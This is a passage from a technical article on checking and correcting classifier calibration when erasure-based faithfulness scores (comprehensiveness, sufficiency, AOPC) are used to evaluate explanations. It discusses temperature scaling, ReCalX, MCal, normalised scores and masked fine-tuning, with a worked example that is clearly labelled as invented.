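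$$P(Y=1 \mid m(\tilde{x})_1=p,\; V=v)=p$$

The features used to check calibration needn't be ones the classifier uses. *I-trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2025) uses data from the 2019 American Housing Survey to show that accuracy, Brier score and ECE are not enough. One model predicted home ownership better than another on all three metrics, but its probabilities gave a biased estimate of the average age of homeowners, while the weaker model's gave an unbiased one.

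Vashistha and Farahi's test multiplies each term of the kernel statistic by a second kernel that is large when two inputs have similar features. In an erasure test, the features could be the review's length or the product it describes. With a poor choice of features or kernels, the test can miss an error. They also assume that the model is already calibrated on average. If it isn't, the test can detect the average error, which the analyst may mistake for a difference between groups.

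Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it can't be checked for a single input, however narrow the groups are. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, a predicted probability of 0.70 differs from its label by either 0.30 or 0.70. No diagram, estimate or test of calibration can therefore validate the comprehensiveness or sufficiency score of a single review.

### A procedure for erasure tests

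Good calibration on full inputs doesn't carry over to erased ones, so the check has to use the inputs that produce the score:

1. Take labelled inputs that played no part in training the classifier or fitting its temperature.
2. Compute the rationales and erase the inputs exactly as the score does, with the same explanation method, the same deletion or mask and the same rationale sizes. Save the logits for the full input, the input without its rationale and the rationale alone.
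3. For every rationale size, compute accuracy, average confidence and calibration error against the original labels. Do this separately for removed and kept rationales.
4. Attach bootstrap intervals. Draw as many original inputs as there are in the sample, with replacement, and keep all the erased versions of each drawn input together. Recompute the results, repeat about 1,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95%.
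5. Recompute the faithfulness scores over a range of temperatures, with the rationales fixed, and see whether the explanation methods keep their order.

Each explanation method needs its own table, because it selects different words and so produces different erased inputs.

In step 3, one should pool all inputs at the same rationale size and group them by the probability the classifier now assigns to each class. Grouping them by the original prediction would bring back information from the deleted words, which could make even a calibrated classifier look underconfident.

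A bootstrap interval for ECE will almost always exclude zero, even for a calibrated classifier, because ECE can't be negative and resampling adds noise of its own. The right baseline is the ECE computed on labels simulated from the classifier's own probabilities.

All the numbers in the next table are invented and describe a two-class sentiment classifier on 2,000 labelled reviews. The calibration error uses ten equal-count bins of the probability of "positive", and a perfectly calibrated classifier would average about 0.02. The last column gives the share of reviews whose predicted class is the same as on the full text.

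| Input | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error (95% interval) | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.02 (0.02–0.04) | – |
| Top 10% of words removed | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.03 (0.02–0.05) | 92% |
| Top 20% removed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.08 (0.07–0.10) | 84% |
| Top 50% removed | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.19 (0.17–0.21) | 70% |
| Only top 10% kept | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 (0.08–0.12) | 85% |
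| Only top 20% kept | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 (0.05–0.08) | 92% |
| Only top 50% kept | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.07 (0.06–0.09) | 97% |

With the top 10% of words removed, confidence matches accuracy and the calibration error is close to what chance would produce. At this size, average comprehensiveness differs from the average difference in frequencies by at most the sum of the two calibration errors, 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. An analyst can read average comprehensiveness as a loss in the chance of being right, with an error of up to about five percentage points, or somewhat more if the true calibration errors are near the top of their intervals.

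As more words are removed, accuracy falls much faster than confidence. This overconfidence makes the drop in probability too small where the predicted class stays the same and too large where it changes. Suppose the two classes behave alike and confidence is distributed the same way whether or not the predicted class changed. With half the words removed, the average probability of the original class is then 0.70 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19 = 0.62, so comprehensiveness is 0.91 − 0.62 = 0.29. The same calculation with accuracy in place of confidence gives a difference in frequencies of 0.35, so 0.29 understates the loss in the chance of being right. An AOPC over the three removal sizes would average one usable value with two distorted ones.

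The classifier is underconfident when it sees only the top 10% of words, which makes the rationale look less sufficient than it is. By the same calculation, sufficiency is 0.27, while the frequencies differ by only 0.19. Since comprehensiveness at 50% was too low, calibration error makes this explanation look worse on both scores.

With half the words kept, average confidence equals accuracy but the calibration error is 0.07, so the classifier must be overconfident at some probabilities and underconfident at others. Average sufficiency may still be nearly right, but a comparison between high-confidence and low-confidence reviews would be unreliable. A reliability diagram would show where overconfidence changes to underconfidence.

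With 200 reviews instead of 2,000, the intervals would be about three times as wide, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.06. The table could still show the overconfidence at 50%, but it couldn't confirm that the probabilities at 10% were accurate.

### Varying the temperature

The temperature check needs labels only to choose the range of temperatures. A sensible range includes the temperatures that fit each row of the table, with some margin. In the invented example, the range would run from below 1, for the short fragments, to well above 1, for the reviews with half their words removed.

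In the earlier example of two methods with a short and a long rationale each, the first method scored higher at a temperature of 1 and the second at 3, with the order changing at about 2.2. If every plausible temperature is below 2, choosing the wrong one won't reverse the first method's lead. If the range includes 2.2, a report should say that the scores don't settle which method is better. Repeating the comparison on bootstrap samples can also show whether a lead depends on a handful of inputs, which is possible at any temperature.

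A ranking that holds at a common temperature can still be wrong if the two methods' erased inputs need different temperatures. Suppose that, with two classes, the predicted class's logit leads by 1 after method A's deletion and by 2 after method B's. At any common temperature, A leaves the lower probability and ranks higher. But if A's erased inputs are calibrated at a temperature of 1 and B's at 3, the calibrated probabilities are 0.73 and 0.66, so B ranks higher. A stricter check varies the two temperatures separately, within the range that the labelled data support for each method. Comparisons between two classifiers always need separate temperatures.

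Changing the temperature covers only one kind of miscalibration. It can't shift all the probabilities towards one class, for example, so a ranking that stays the same across temperatures doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. That ranking still supports a claim about which method ranks first, even when the calibration table shows that the scores can't be read as changes in the chance of being right.

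### Language models as classifiers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. The analyst has to turn these into class probabilities, usually by taking the probabilities of the label words and rescaling them to sum to one. If "positive" has a probability of 0.30 and "negative" has 0.10, the class probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

Rescaling can greatly change an erasure score. Suppose that removing the rationale lowers the two probabilities to 0.06 and 0.02, because the model is now more likely to begin with some other word. The raw probability of "positive" has dropped from 0.30 to 0.06, giving a score of 0.24, but the rescaled probability is still 0.75, giving a score of 0. The raw drop shows that the model has become less likely to answer with a label at all, while the ratio between the two labels is unchanged. Calibration checks should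 use raw or rescaled probabilities to match the score, and it helps to report the total probability of all the labels at each rationale size.

The total is especially likely to fall if the deletions reach the instructions. Tropeano and colleagues scored the importance of tokens in both the task prompt and the example, so removing the highest-scoring half could delete part of the question format or the answer options. Deleting tokens only from the example avoids this.

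If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The first token alone can't distinguish labels that start with the same word, such as "not relevant" and "not sure". Products tend to be smaller for longer labels, so some analysts use the geometric mean per token instead, which can change the predicted class. Suppose "true" is one token with a probability of 0.20, and "not enough information" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The product for the longer label is 0.15, so the predicted class is "true", with a rescaled probability of 0.57. The geometric mean for the longer label is 0.53, which makes it the predicted class, with a rescaled probability of 0.73. The two rules therefore define different classifiers with different calibration. Analysts need to choose one rule before scoring the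 explanations and use it for every erased input. Using single letters as labels avoids the problem but requires a different prompt, so the calibration check has to be repeated.

Some commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. A label missing from the list has at most the smallest probability on it, which limits the error without removing it. If an interface returns only text, one can ask the same question many times with the interface's sampling temperature set to 1 and count how often each label appears. With 100 answers for the full input and 100 for the erased one, a single comprehensiveness score has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 when the probabilities are near 0.5. For an average over 200 inputs, the margin from this sampling shrinks to about 0.01.

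Estimating confidence by counting answers also distorts the calibration check. If a label's true probability is 0.90, all ten answers will give that label 35% of the time, and the analyst will record a confidence of 1 instead of 0.90. This makes a calibrated model look overconfident, and the only direct fix is to collect more answers per input. Recorded probabilities of 0 or 1 also stay the same at every temperature, which makes the temperature check unreliable.

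Asking the model to state its confidence takes only one answer per input. One can check the stated confidence for calibration like any other. But a faithfulness score computed from it measures how deleting part of the input changes the model's stated confidence, so it isn't comparable with comprehensiveness or sufficiency computed from label probabilities.

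## Recalibrating the model or changing the score

When a classifier fails the calibration check, an analyst can correct its probabilities, use a score that depends less on them, or train the model to handle missing features. These options range from fitting a single number to training a new model. Correcting the probabilities is useful for an analyst who wants to interpret a drop in probability as a lower chance of being right, but it can make the score describe the model less accurately.

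### A temperature for each erasure level

Ordinary temperature scaling is the easiest correction to apply. It is enough if full and erased inputs need about the same temperature, which an analyst can check by fitting a temperature to each row of the calibration table. In the invented table for the sentiment classifier, no single temperature suits all three kinds of input. Full reviews need a temperature of roughly 1. Reviews without their top half need about 3, which lowers their confidence from 0.81 to 0.62, their accuracy. Reviews reduced to their top tenth need about 0.6, which raises their confidence from 0.70 to 0.80.

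Decker and colleagues designed their method, ReCalX, for this situation. It fits one temperature for each band of erasure levels:

1. Take labelled inputs that the model didn't see in training. Decker and colleagues use 200.
2. Divide the erasure levels from 0 to 1 into bands of equal width, such as ten bands.
3. For each input and each band, erase several random sets of features whose size falls within the band. With ten sets per input, each band gets 2,000 erased inputs, which keep their original labels.
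4. In each band, find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy.
5. Whenever the explanation method queries the model, work out what fraction of the features is missing and divide the logits by that band's temperature.

A full input belongs to the lowest band, so it has the same temperature as inputs missing up to a tenth of their features. The model's weights don't change, and looking up the temperature adds only milliseconds to an explanation. Decker and colleagues report that a few hundred labelled inputs are enough for most of the possible improvement and that using more than ten bands adds little.

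ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error across erasure levels in every reported case. On tabular data, the reductions ranged from 6.9% (ResNet on Credit, 0.083 to 0.077) to 92.3% (MLP on Covertype, 0.080 to 0.006). On photographs, they ranged from 80.3% to 97.4%, leaving errors between 0.007 and 0.030. If the errors on full and erased inputs are both 0.01, then by Pinsker's inequality average comprehensiveness differs from the difference in frequencies by at most 0.14.

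That bound applies only if the errors are equally small on the inputs that the explanation produces, but ReCalX fits its temperatures on random deletions. It also gives the same temperature to all inputs with the same fraction missing. A review without its top-ranked half and a review with only that half both have an erasure level of 0.5, but in the invented table the first needs a temperature of about 3 and the second about 1. To correct both scores, an analyst would have to use the erased inputs of the explanation under test and fit one temperature for inputs without the rationale and another for inputs with only the rationale.

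### Better rankings, steadier explanations

Decker and colleagues also tested whether ReCalX improves explanations. They computed Shapley values for tabular models, averaged them over 1,000 inputs to rank the features, removed the top features from the data and retrained the model. They considered a ranking better if removing its top features raised the loss more. On the electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. On the four datasets shown in the main results, the ReCalX ranking consistently led to a higher loss wherever the two rankings differed.

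Retraining makes this a test of which features carry information about the label that the remaining features can't replace. If the original model relied on one of two duplicate features, removing it wouldn't hurt the performance of the retrained model, which could use the other. The result therefore supports using ReCalX to find features that are useful for prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the new ranking describes the original model more faithfully.

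The second test measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly, though a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. It covered four image models, three explanation methods and two ways of erasing pixels, with 200 photographs for each combination. ReCalX lowered both the average and the maximum change in all 24 combinations. For LIME on the vision transformer with zeroed pixels, the average fell from 1.50 to 1.16. The smallest drop in the maximum was from 0.777 to 0.776.

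In their earlier workshop paper, Decker and colleagues compared the explanations with maps of where people looked for evidence in the photographs. For Shapley values on DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240. The share of positive importance inside the box around the labelled object also rose, from 36% to 38%. Both measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a faithful explanation of a model that recognises a boat by the water around it should fall outside the box.

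### Whether a recalibrated model is still the same model

One objection to recalibration is that it replaces the model the analyst wanted to explain. Decker and colleagues respond by requiring the correction to be information-preserving, meaning that for every set of visible features, the corrected output carries as much information about the true class as the raw output. They prove that strictly monotonic corrections to the class probabilities meet this requirement. Temperature scaling also meets it and leaves the predicted class unchanged.

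This answer only partly works, because a correction can preserve all the information and still change the probability differences that make up comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With a single temperature, at least, a word that the model ignores still has no effect on the score, since deleting it changes neither the logits nor the formula that converts them into probabilities.

A temperature that varies with the erasure level doesn't have this property. Suppose a two-class model gives the predicted class a logit 2 higher than the other class's, both before and after a word is deleted. If the temperature is 1 for the full input and 2 for the shortened one, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The word gets a comprehensiveness of 0.15 even though deleting it didn't change the difference between the logits.

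The same thing happens with Shapley values, which are normally zero for any feature the model ignores. In the next example, the model uses feature A and ignores feature B. The model's lead is 2 when A is visible and 0 when A is missing. The temperature is 1 when both features are visible and 2 when one is missing.

| | Both visible | Only A | Only B | Neither | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
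|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0 |
| Temperature by level | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.306 | 0.075 |

Using a separate temperature for each level moves about a fifth of A's importance to B. The explanation then describes a combined system whose output depends on how many features are missing as well as which ones. Nobody deploys that system, because full inputs always get the first level's temperature.

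In a more extreme case, calibration can hide a faithful explanation altogether. For example, a classifier might decide whether a review is positive from the reviewer's initials, which have nothing to do with the label. If its confidence is always 0.95 and the classes are equally common, it is right only half the time. The best temperature is then infinite, which turns every probability into 0.50. An explanation that marks the initials is perfectly faithful, and deleting them might lower the raw probability from 0.95 to 0.50, but the calibrated drop is zero. That drop correctly measures how much evidence about the review was lost, but not how much the classifier relied on the initials.

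The objection therefore holds when ReCalX is used only to describe the model, but it matters little when the analyst wants to know how the chance of being right changes. An analyst who reports calibrated scores should also report the raw ones. Comparing each rationale with a random one of the same size also helps, because both get the same temperature and a general shift between levels affects both.

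### Correcting a tilt towards one class

Temperature scaling cannot correct a model that favours the wrong class when features are missing. If 60% of reviews are positive and a classifier gives an empty review a 0.90 probability of being positive, a temperature of about 5.4 lowers this to 0.60. If the classifier instead gives the empty review 0.30, temperature scaling can raise this only towards 0.50, because it never moves a probability past an even split.

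Sridhar and colleagues introduced a more flexible correction in 2026, called MCal. It multiplies the list of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant for each class:

$$z \mapsto Wz + b$$

This takes 12 numbers for three classes but about a million for 1,000 classes, so they recommend penalising large values or using a diagonal matrix, which scales each logit separately. Fitting is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. They recommend a separate correction for each erasure level.

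MCal fits the output on an erased input to the class that the model predicted on the full input, not to the correct label. If the fit succeeds, a corrected probability of 0.70 for "positive" means that the model predicts "positive" on the full input in 70% of such cases. Calibrating against the model's own predictions suits a test of faithfulness better than ReCalX's target does, and it satisfies the guideline against using gold labels. A drop in the corrected probability therefore doesn't measure a drop in the chance that the model is right.

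Sridhar and colleagues measured how far missing features shift the frequencies of the predicted classes on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. For XGBoost on a breast cancer dataset, the shift was 0.102 with no correction and 0.213 with XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values. Temperature scaling left the shift at 0.102, retraining on erased inputs lowered it to 0.006, and MCal lowered it to 0.00002. MCal often did better than retraining, although retraining had the smallest shift on the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues also report that accuracy improved at every erasure level.

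MCal alters the model more than ReCalX does, because it can change the predicted class. It also makes faithfulness scores harder to interpret. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency after the correction, but MCal's training objective raises the probability of the original class when random features are missing. Sufficiency therefore tends to improve for any rationale, even a random one, and comprehensiveness tends to get worse. Scoring random rationales before and after the correction would show how much of the gain comes from the explanations.

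Using a separate correction for each level creates a further problem on full inputs. MCal's target for these inputs is the class that already has the highest logit, so scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. Confidence therefore keeps rising towards 1 until training stops, and every comprehensiveness score starts from an inflated probability.

### Rescaling the score for each model

Instead of changing the model's probabilities, an analyst can change how the score uses them. Edin and colleagues propose Normalized AOPC, which places each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking of the words could obtain on the same model and input:

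$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

Their printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give scores between −1 and 0, but their algorithm uses the formula above. For comprehensiveness, 1 is the best possible score and 0 the worst.

In their example of two linear models with four features, the possible raw scores run from 0.50 to 0.75 for the first model and from 0.35 to 0.90 for the second. After each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ranking given by the true weights scores 1 on both models because it is the best ranking for each. A ranking with a raw score of 0.675 gets 0.70 on the first model and 0.59 on the second.

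Finding the two limits takes most of the computation. An exact search covers about 479 million orders for 12 words, but it needs at most 4,096 runs of the model, because the output at each step depends only on which words are missing, and 12 words have 4,096 subsets. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the $B$ best partial orders at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ runs for $N$ words. With $B = 5$, the search took about a minute for a 100-word input and ten minutes for a 512-token input, using BERT on a data-centre graphics processor. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the limits became stable only at $B = 1000$.

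Edin and colleagues recommend normalising whenever someone compares models or interprets a score on its own. Large differences between models can remain after normalising. On Yelp reviews, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for one RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' simplifying assumptions fit the RoBERTa model less well, but haven't tested this.

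Like dividing by the null difference, this normalisation adjusts the range of the score but doesn't remove the effect of saturation within it. For example, at a single rationale size, an input might have a lead of 6 that stays at 6 after the worst deletion, falls to 2 after the explanation's deletion, and falls to −2 after the best deletion. The normalised score is then 0.13 at a temperature of 1 and 0.41 at a temperature of 3. A comparison between an overconfident and a calibrated model can therefore still be misleading after normalisation.

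### Log-odds and changed predictions

Measuring drops in log-odds avoids saturation. With two classes, the log-odds of the predicted class equal its lead in logits, so a deletion that lowers the lead from 6 to 2 scores 4, and one that lowers it from 1 to −1 scores 2. Using a single temperature for all inputs divides every drop by the same number, so the ranking of explanation methods stays the same even after averaging over rationale sizes and inputs.

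Log-odds have no upper limit, so a few extreme inputs can decide the average. Suppose the predicted class has log-odds of 1 on nine of ten reviews and 40 on the tenth. One explanation method lowers the log-odds by 2 on every review, which changes nine predictions. Another has no effect on the nine and lowers the tenth from 40 to 15. The second method gets the higher average, 2.5 against 2, although it changes no predictions and the predicted class on the tenth review still has a probability above 0.999999. Reporting the median next to the average would show the problem, since the second method's median is 0.

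Analysts should compute log-odds from logits where they can. In the 32-bit numbers that many programs use, the predicted class's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its lead exceeds about 17, which makes the log-odds infinite. The raw logit of the predicted class is not a safe substitute for the log-odds, because a deletion that lowers every logit by 3 changes that logit but not the probabilities.

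With more than two classes, the log-odds of the predicted class depend on all the other classes, and changing the temperature no longer divides every drop by the same number. It still does if the score is the predicted class's lead in log-probability over one fixed class, such as the second most probable class on the full input. However, this score leaves out any probability that the deletion moves to a third class.

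Applying Edin and colleagues' normalisation to log-odds would combine the advantages of both. In the example with leads between 6 and −2, the drop to 2 covers half the possible range, so the normalised score is 0.5 at any temperature. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so no single input can dominate the average. There seems to be no published test of this combination. The score would still be unstable on inputs where no deletion changes the output much, because the denominator would be close to zero.

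Counting changed predictions removes confidence from the score. An analyst records how often deleting the rationale changes the predicted class, or how many words must be deleted before the class changes. These counts are the same before and after ReCalX, even though it gives each erasure level its own temperature. They can also be computed with interfaces that return only a label.

The counts are coarse, however. If 30% of predictions change in a test on 200 inputs, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The counts also depend on the model. Edin and colleagues expect them to give better scores to models that rely on few features. If their two linear models predict "yes" when the output is above 0.5, deleting the most important feature changes the second model's prediction, but the first model's prediction changes only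 after two deletions, even though both explanations are perfectly faithful. The counts also don't correct missingness bias.

### Training on masked inputs

Erased inputs cause fewer problems if the model has learned to handle them. In their version of this training, called Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training example that keeps the label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six text datasets, but the models became much more robust to missing words.

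This training is meant to calibrate the model directly on randomly erased inputs. A model that minimises cross-entropy over the whole population predicts, for each erased input, the class frequencies among the originals that could have produced it. A model trained on limited data can still become overconfident on erased inputs, as it can on full ones. The training copies also suit sufficiency better than comprehensiveness, because they have all lost at least half their tokens, while Hase and colleagues' comprehensiveness test removes 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

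In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tune RoBERTa on every erasure level. Half the examples in each batch are intact, and the other half have a random share of their tokens masked, anywhere from 0% to 100%. On 16 datasets, this did not generally reduce performance on intact text. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic question-answering datasets.

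A fully masked input contains no information except its length, so a model's accuracy on it should be about the same as if it always chose the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, and models with masked fine-tuning roughly matched it. Madsen and colleagues then masked inputs according to an explanation and compared the network's internal activations on them with its activations on randomly masked validation text. Only masked fine-tuning made the two consistently indistinguishable. This comparison is useful because it covers selective removal, but familiar activations don't guarantee calibrated probabilities.

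Their faithfulness score also differs from comprehensiveness. They mask the most important tokens a few at a time, recomputing the explanation after each step, and measure how much lower the model's performance is than when random tokens are masked. Because performance depends on the correct labels, the score conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline. On SST-2, the area between the two performance curves was 12% for a simple gradient method and 52% for leave-one-out, which masks each token in turn and records the change in output. Another gradient method scored −4%, worse than random. A beam search for the best masking order reached 56%, but it optimises the faithfulness score itself.

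Madsen and colleagues conclude that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, especially those that rely on masking. They have no direct comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the score invalid for a model that can't handle masks. Instead, they compare their results with an older method that retrains the model after each round of masking. On SST-2, the gradient method's relative score was 40% with masked fine-tuning and 26% with repeated retraining. They call this comparison imperfect because the models differ and retraining on masked data can leak the correct label.

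The objection to recalibration applies more strongly to training on masked inputs, because the new model may rely on different words from the original. Hase and colleagues accept that it is a different model. This doesn't matter if the organisation deploys the new model, as Madsen and colleagues intend, but the objection remains if someone wants to explain a model already in use.

Masked fine-tuning relies on language models that have learned to predict masked words. For models that generate text from left to right, Madsen and colleagues suggest adding masks in further training, or telling an instruction-tuned model in the prompt that some words may be redacted. The second option takes almost no extra work, but it changes the prompt, so the calibration check must be repeated with the new wording.

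### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on what the analyst wants from the score:

| Use | Remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Describing how one model's output changes | Raw probabilities with log-odds drops | Unusual outputs on erased inputs |
| Ranking explanation methods on one model | A range of temperatures, with log-odds or changed predictions as a second score | Close rankings may stay undecided |
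| Comparing several models | Normalized AOPC, preferably with similar calibration or log-odds | Cost of finding the limits |
| Reading a drop as a loss in the chance of being right | Temperatures fitted on the explanation's own erased inputs | Needs labels and holds only for groups |

ReCalX is usually unnecessary for ranking explanation methods on one model, and its temperatures can reorder the methods when the analyst averages over rationale sizes. If two methods swap ranks between raw probabilities and log-odds, which one ranks higher depends on how the analyst weighs confident inputs against unsure ones, and more calibration data won't resolve that.

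Comparisons between models may need both calibration and normalisation. If searching for the limits takes too much computation, researchers can instead report each model's score next to its own random baseline, which needs less but gives only one fixed point on each scale.

If the scores will be read as absolute values, the analyst should fit the temperatures on one set of labelled inputs and repeat the calibration check on another. If large errors remain at some rationale size, as they did for one network on the Credit dataset, a temperature is probably too simple a correction. A matrix correction like MCal's, fitted to the true labels instead of the model's predictions, could also remove a bias towards one class, but it needs more labels and can change the predicted class.

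An organisation that hasn't yet trained its model can choose masked fine-tuning for any of the four uses, because this training makes the erased inputs less unusual for the model. Someone who can only query a finished model for labels is limited to counting changed predictions, which can rank explanation methods when the differences between them are large.
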